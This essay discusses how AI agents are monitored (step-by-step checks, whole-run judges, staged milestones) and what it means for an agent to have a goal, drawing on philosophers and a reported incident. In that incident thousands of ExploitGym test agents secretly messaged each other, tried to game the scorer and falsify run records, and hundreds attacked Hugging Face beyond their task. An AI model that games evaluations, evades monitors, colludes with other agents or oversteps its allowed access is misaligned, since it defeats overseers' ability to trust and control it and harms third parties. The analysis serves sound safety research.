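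*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) scores an agent by the share of a task's parts it completed, rather than by single steps. Its judge reads the whole run at once and identifies which parts each step was aimed at and whether the step advanced or completed them. This method is closer to Anscombe's "Why?" questions about the man at the pump. However, a part counts as completed if any step completed it, so an agent that repaired the unreliable test in week four and switched it off again in week eight could still get credit for the repair. Somebody also has to divide the task into parts first, which is easy for "book a hotel and email the receipt" and hard for "keep the project in good shape".

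### From single actions to sequences

In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared how well signals from single steps and scores for whole runs could tell whether an agent had left its assigned task. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Their best single-step signal reached 73.49%, while the whole-run scores reached 97.45% to 98.86%. The whole-run scores were also based on more relevant questions, such as whether the agent was still pursuing the user's objective, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

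OpenAI came to a similar view after testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that many safety controls handle one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden and asking the user if it is sensitive. With this model, every step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore began to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as "is this action allowed?"

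OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get round a restriction, it can stop the session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. This is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because OpenAI gives no figures and a replayed run may go differently from the original. The episode is better evidence that checking single actions wasn't enough, because OpenAI reached that conclusion despite having good reason to prefer a simple filter.

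### Where step checks do better

Step checks are still useful for requirements that apply to every step. If the owner forbids her agent to open the password file, the agent obeys her if and only if it complies at every step, so one violation is enough to show that it disobeyed, whatever the rest of the run was for. Yang and colleagues use this rule in a version of CRATE for detecting safety problems, where one risky step makes the whole run unsafe.

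The rule is hard to apply accurately. On 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs, this version was right 71.1% of the time with Qwen. With GPT-4o, it caught 90.2% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about two thirds of the safe ones. Some prohibitions also can't be enforced by checking single steps. "Never spend more than $1,000 on computing time" limits a total, so a check that examines each $50 purchase separately will never flag a violation.

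Checking each step can also stop a harmful action before it happens. Judging the finished run is too late if the agent has already deleted customers' data. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcing permissions and limits on data use with checks immediately before and after each action. For actions the agent can't undo, the check beforehand is the important one.

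Checking each step also finds faults that don't change the result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs whose fault didn't alter the reply, depending on the type of fault. Those replies were identical to the ones in the correct runs, so the model could only have been right by luck. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

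In a third condition the model saw every step, but the question was only whether the reply was good. It then flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the correct ones, compared with 100 points when it had to check each step. Showing a judge the whole run is therefore not enough, because it may not look at the parts that matter unless somebody asks about them. (The test suits step checks particularly well, since every fault was in a single step. A repair that the agent puts off for nine weeks isn't.)

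Step checks are quick and cheap when a program can apply simple rules, but less so when a language model has to check every step, as many current systems require. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that its method, which needs fewer calls to a model, cost about a sixth as much as AgentRx. The paper also reports that the method matched human judgments of where runs had failed more often than AgentRx did, by roughly 20 to 35 percentage points on one set of runs.

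### Checking in stages

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, argue that a single step is too small to judge and a whole run too large. Their system derives milestones from the task and judges the steps leading up to each one. It stops a dangerous action as soon as the agent attempts it, but assesses progress only after an action is complete. It can also end a run that isn't making progress, which saved 17.74% of the steps on one benchmark and 8.40% on another.

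Shi and colleagues report that judging in stages improved "discriminability" by over 85%, meaning that the scores of different models lay further apart than when a judge scored whole runs. The scores weren't necessarily more accurate, since a judge's consistent errors can also spread them out.

Reviewing the software project in stages is an attractive compromise. After every release, the owner could ask what the agent had postponed and whether the reason still held. This resembles the intermediate policies that Tenenbaum recommends to writers, and it has the same weakness, because the owner has to invent the milestones herself and an agent can meet all of them even if the project is not in good shape.

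*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) observes that research on whole runs overwhelmingly looks for errors and seldom measures behaviour that is independent of whether the agent got things right. The aim of a run can also be independent of whether the agent got things right. An agent that cares only about a clean status page may do three months of faultless work if the owner's project happens to need nothing that would make the page look worse. A judge who searches the record for mistakes will find none, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the agent's aim unless that aim and the owner's called for different actions at some point.

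## When is it right to say that the system itself has the goal?

In some runs, the agent reaches a point where two possible aims would call for different actions. Its choice there can show an observer what the run was for. Whether the aim was the agent's own is a separate question, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would settle it. Their answers are easiest to compare on a real case, and some of OpenAI's agents left a very long record of one in July 2026.

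### What were the agents after?

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tests. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tests are unintentionally impossible to complete that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

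METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of the first messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper about ExploitGym and mistakenly concluded that the scorer would check the record of each run to see whether the agent had got its flag in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. Agents who believed in the check would gain much more from learning about the scorer than from getting another copy of the answers.

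The agents' earlier activity supports the same conclusion. In the day or so before the attack, they used the message board mostly to work on ways of making a cheat look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that work.

The investigators could also read the reasoning that the agents wrote before they acted. They had a language model go through the runs of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list every reason it found:

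| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Resources and access that the agents could share | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the practice program reset | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

That is between three and four reasons per agent. When asked for one main reason, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

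These last figures are uncertain. METR had no time to check them carefully, and the agents' two main reasons are hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records of other runs to see how the scorer had treated them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted the reasons, also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The fact that the agents already had their flags is stronger evidence, because it depends much less on how anyone sorts their reasons.

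An even better test would have been to tell fresh copies of the agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they still attacked. Nobody could try this, because OpenAI had since deactivated the internal research model that nearly all of the agents ran on. The closest evidence in the record comes from an agent that coordinated much of the work. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might lead back to the practice programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its run ended soon afterwards, so it may just have used up its budget.

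METR's reading is therefore probably right about most of the agents. It leaves open what it means to say that they "wanted" anything.

### A pattern that predicts

You can predict a chess computer's next move in three ways: by calculating what its circuits will do, by studying its program, or by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will find a good move. Daniel Dennett calls the third the *intentional stance*. He thinks that a system has beliefs and desires if this stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range of situations, and that nothing further has to be true inside it.

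Dennett thought that the intentional stance picks out something real, not a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares. But he or somebody else could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

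The agents' behaviour has a pattern of this kind, so Dennett would say that they had the goal of passing. They tried to have the real program replaced with an easier practice one, to alter the records of what they had done, and to interfere with the grading. These actions have little in common as commands, but they all make sense as ways to get a pass on an impossible task from a scorer that reads the record. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass and mistakenly believed the task was impossible could have roughly predicted what they would do next. Without that belief the behaviour makes no sense, because the agents already had what they needed to pass.

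He would find it harder to say which goal the system has. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a post by one of the investigators, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. METR's reading is compatible with this, since understanding the scorer could be a means to passing, as pumping was a means to poisoning the household.

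But some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Experiments on the scorer could often help only later agents, because an agent stops running once it submits its work. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then agreed because it thought the scorer would probably reject its work anyway. Another, which had first proposed the experiments, withdrew its own at the last minute because it judged the risk to its task too high. The goal "complete your own task" predicts the second agent's choice more easily than the first's, and the opposite is true of "help the group find a way past the scorer".

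*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that people may say a system is pursuing a goal only because they have no better way to predict it. Their statement is about the system, and not just their own ignorance, if the goal accurately predicts what the system does in new situations. METR worked out its reading after the events, and nobody has been able to test it on new ones, so by Dennett's own standard the case for it is good but incomplete.

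### Do long tasks require wanting?

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further, arguing that being able to do long, difficult tasks and having wants are more or less the same thing. In his account, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to talk as if it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

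His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anything that takes on a long task in the real world will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. It can't carry a plan for every possible obstacle, because the plan would be far too big. It has to work out what to do as it goes along.
3. If each obstacle sent it off towards a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
4. So a system that succeeds reliably must keep turning back towards the same target.

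Soares added that this target need not be the one its makers intended. Human wants led people to have many descendants in the conditions in which they evolved, but contraception later let people satisfy some of those wants without having children.

Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argued in 2018 that we can't conclude that a competent agent has a goal just because its preferences obey the usual axioms and it therefore acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history, the robot is a perfect maximiser, but we have learned nothing about what it will do if someone tries to switch it off. This objection does little damage to Soares's own argument for the same conclusion, which rests on overcoming obstacles, because a twitching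 robot doesn't finish projects.

Paul Christiano's objection is stronger. A system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, and it would do the same for Y if asked. Soares's defenders answer that nobody can get a complete plan from such a system in advance, so it has to keep responding to events. Their critics reply that it can simply be asked again after each event, as the software around a language model does in the agent loop. The target then stays fixed because it is in the instruction, and the model supplies only the skill at choosing actions.

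One can still say that the whole system, including the instruction, wants X. Christiano accepts this, but points out that anyone can then change what it wants by typing a different instruction. People who worry about dangerous AI are concerned with wants that we can neither control nor test, and he thinks Soares's argument treats wants we can change as if they were wants of that kind. He seems to be right, because the four steps show that something must keep the target fixed through a long task, but not that the model does this.

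A company can pursue a plan for ten years even though none of its employees cares about the plan. One participant in the debate replied that the employees do want to please their bosses, who want to please theirs. So people at every level want something, but it need not be the company's plan. Christiano's approval-directed agent would be similar, since it aims only at the next rating.

The July incident complicates Christiano's picture. The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it, while still trying to get the pass the instructions asked for. OpenAI's written instructions therefore can't be all that kept them pursuing a pass. Training may have contributed, and so may the other agents, whose requests they may have treated as further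 instructions.

### A state that steers

Dennett and Soares both judge from the outside whether a system has a goal. Many philosophers also require an internal state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. On this *representational* view, the program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up moves in a giant table has no goal, however well it plays, because nothing in it represents winning.

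In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by asking whether they have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. On the first question, they argue that such models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation. Depending on the theory, a state that represents a thing must carry information about it, be caused by it, share its structure or have the function of tracking it.

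A system can represent something without aiming at it. A thermometer, for example, represents a room's temperature but has no goal for it. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has therefore asked whether language models contain states that resemble intentions as distinct from beliefs. He discusses his paper on the subject, including planning and what he calls *directive function*, in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* In terms of Anscombe's example, an intention is like the shopper's list, which directs what he buys, and a belief is like the detective's list, which only records what he buys.

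The two lists are hard to tell apart for a language model. The early activations for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku affected the line of verse it wrote. But a model that both predicts and writes text will tend to write whatever it predicts, so a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit" would have the same effect.

One way to tell a prediction from an intention would be to force a few words into the middle of the line that make "rabbit" hard to reach. A mere prediction should be replaced by a new one, but an intention should at least sometimes steer the rest of the line back towards "rabbit", just as the shopper who finds margarine in his basket goes back for butter.

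METR did not have the agents' activations from the July incident, so a representationalist can only go by what the agents wrote. The agents wrote down their aims, and these notes shaped what they and others did next, which looks like directive function. But their reasoning also contains representations that had very little effect on what they did. Agents often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but nearly all of them continued. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a rare exception, an agent asked the others whether it might email a researcher to request access to some data, then dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

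Both kinds of agent represented a limit on what they should do, but only the second kind was guided by it. Similarly, if the software project owner's instruction appears at the top of every entry in her agent's record, the agent may be following the instruction, or it may be copying it out and doing something else.

### Planning, correction and commitment

Some accounts of agency ask for a whole set of abilities, not one special state. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

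- representing its surroundings, its own condition and what it could do
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
- attaching an expected value to each option
- choosing and starting an action on that basis
- planning and monitoring sequences of actions over time
- learning when results differ from what it expected
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent with a low profile, and they say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner. A grain of sand that the current happens to carry along the same path isn't an agent at all.

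By this measure the agents in July did well on planning and learning. They kept projects going for days, and when an explanation for a recurring fault didn't fit new reports, they dropped it and collected more data. They also showed some commitment of the kind Bratman describes, in which a past decision limits later choices. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another agent considered replacing the file, looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. Elsewhere the commitment was weaker, as when one agent invited objections to a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for them.

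Independence is harder to judge. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of present AI systems, which can choose only sub-goals and plans, like a driverless taxi whose passenger names the destination. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their tests, the attack was a sub-goal in this sense. But some agents gave up their own pass to help the others, and it is much less clear that they were still serving a goal anyone at OpenAI had set.

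### Clean and messy goals

All of this assumes that an agent's goal is separate from its abilities. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an agent's goal-directedness *clean* if its thinking divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If training changes the goal in the slot, the same engine will pursue the new one just as well. Goal-directedness is *messy* if it comes from a tangle of local habits, impulses and rules of thumb, so that the agent's goals can't be clearly separated from its beliefs and skills.

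Carlsmith admits that the distinction isn't fully clear to him, and he treats it as a matter of degree, with people somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, but she can also walk past a jar of cookies and find one in her hand without having decided to take it. He also imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work for its own sake. Bob would probably do the job less well than Fred, because his compassion affects what he notices and how firmly he can push an animal into a cage. This suggests that his goals and abilities aren't separate.

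If an agent's goal is clean, we can use it to predict what the agent will do almost anywhere. If the goal is messy, "its goal is X" summarises how a bundle of habits worked out in familiar conditions, and in new conditions those habits may no longer work together towards X. Christiano's system that pursues Y as readily as X is an extreme case of clean goal-directedness.

The aims of the agents in July look fairly messy. Many joined whatever work was under way without much thought about whether it would help with their task. They often had no clear account of how the attack would help at all, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of their willingness to take assignments could have been habit. "They wanted to understand the scorer" is a fair summary, but it makes their aim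 sound more definite than it was.

A sceptic could refuse to attribute any goal to the system. Someone with this attitude, which Carlsmith describes, says only that a model is a policy that earned high reward in training, and doesn't predict what it will do elsewhere. The sceptic will never attribute the wrong goal, but the owner of the software project needs a prediction to decide whether to give her agent another three months.

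### Whose goal was it?

So far "the agents" has covered several different things that could have a goal.

All the agents ran on a couple of models, but the goal of getting past this particular scorer didn't belong to the models themselves. The same models given other work would not have pursued it. At most, they had a general tendency, such as to look for another way to pass when a task seems impossible. That tendency belongs to a model in the way that stubbornness belongs to a person.

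The goal "pass this test" fits a single run well, since each agent had its own task, record and budget. The larger project is hard to attribute to one run because work on it continued across runs. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer called the first agent "my predecessor" and continued the work.

*The model with its tools and instructions* is the most natural owner of a goal like getting the flag, since without the instruction there would be no flag to get. This answer also fits the software project, because no session in an arrangement like Holloran's lasts longer than part of a day. Whatever has the goal of keeping the project in good shape for three months must therefore include the notes that each session leaves for the next. If the project's owner replaces the model in week six and the work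 continues in the same direction, then the instruction and the notes were providing much of that direction.

*The group.* Chai and Railton allow that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent. The July group divided its labour. The newcomer sent out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 runs that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Members took risks for information that only the others could use. But the group was also disorderly. Agents ignored one another's requests to wait and sometimes overwrote one another's work.

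On Dennett's test, the group has a goal if treating it as one agent predicts more than treating its members separately. It does here, because it would have been hard to predict which agent would run the next experiment on the scorer, but fairly safe to predict that one of them would. Similarly, in the stockbroker example, somebody else could have placed the same order. A representationalist would look for a state of the group that stood for the goal and steered the group, and the message board is a reasonable candidate. So "find a general way past the scorer" seems to have been the group's goal, while most members also had the narrower goal of passing their own test. An investigator who examined one run at a time would have found the narrower goal and some generosity toward other agents that it didn't explain.

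### What an owner can say about "good shape"

The goals in this case were at least fairly definite, since an agent either passes a test or fails it. The owner of the software project set a vague aim, and what she can say about her agent depends on which view she takes:

| View | What she would have to find | What she could then say |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's | "Good shape" predicts the agent's choices in new situations better than "clean status page" does | The agent has the aim |
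| Soares's | The project recovers from many different setbacks while the agent runs it | The agent, with its instruction, wants the project in good shape |
| Representational | Something in the agent stands for good shape and steers its steps | The agent has the aim, even if it fails |
| Planning and commitment | The agent decides what good shape requires, keeps to that and corrects it when it turns out badly | The agent has the aim to some degree |
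| The sceptic's | Good results | The agent's habits have suited this project so far |

Vagueness causes the least trouble for Dennett's account, because we can still make useful predictions from a vague goal. If we say that the agent wants the project in good shape, we can predict that it will come back to the unreliable test after the release, though not whether it will close the forty old bug reports.

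Wanting, in Soares's sense, requires a target that the agent returns to, and "good shape" has no exact boundary. The owner can still apply the idea to clear failures. If the agent restores the project after broken builds, lost data and a component that no longer works, then in this sense it wants the project out of that kind of trouble. This doesn't settle what the agent wants once the project is well clear of trouble, which is where a vague aim is most open to interpretation.

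For a representationalist, the difficulty is deciding whether the inner state represents the agent's own idea of a healthy project or whatever the owner would accept as one. Shah once thought that an agent acting on other people's goals isn't goal-directed itself. He no longer holds that view, but still thinks it important to distinguish such an agent from one with its own goals.

The owner could test for this by telling her agent, halfway through, that she now wants fewer features and fewer releases. An agent that aims at whatever she would accept should change its plans, while one with its own idea of a healthy project may argue, or agree and carry on as before. Most owners would prefer the agent that changes its plans, but they can't ask it to settle questions they have left open. If the owner has never decided how many open bug reports are too many, her agent's aim doesn't include a number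 either.
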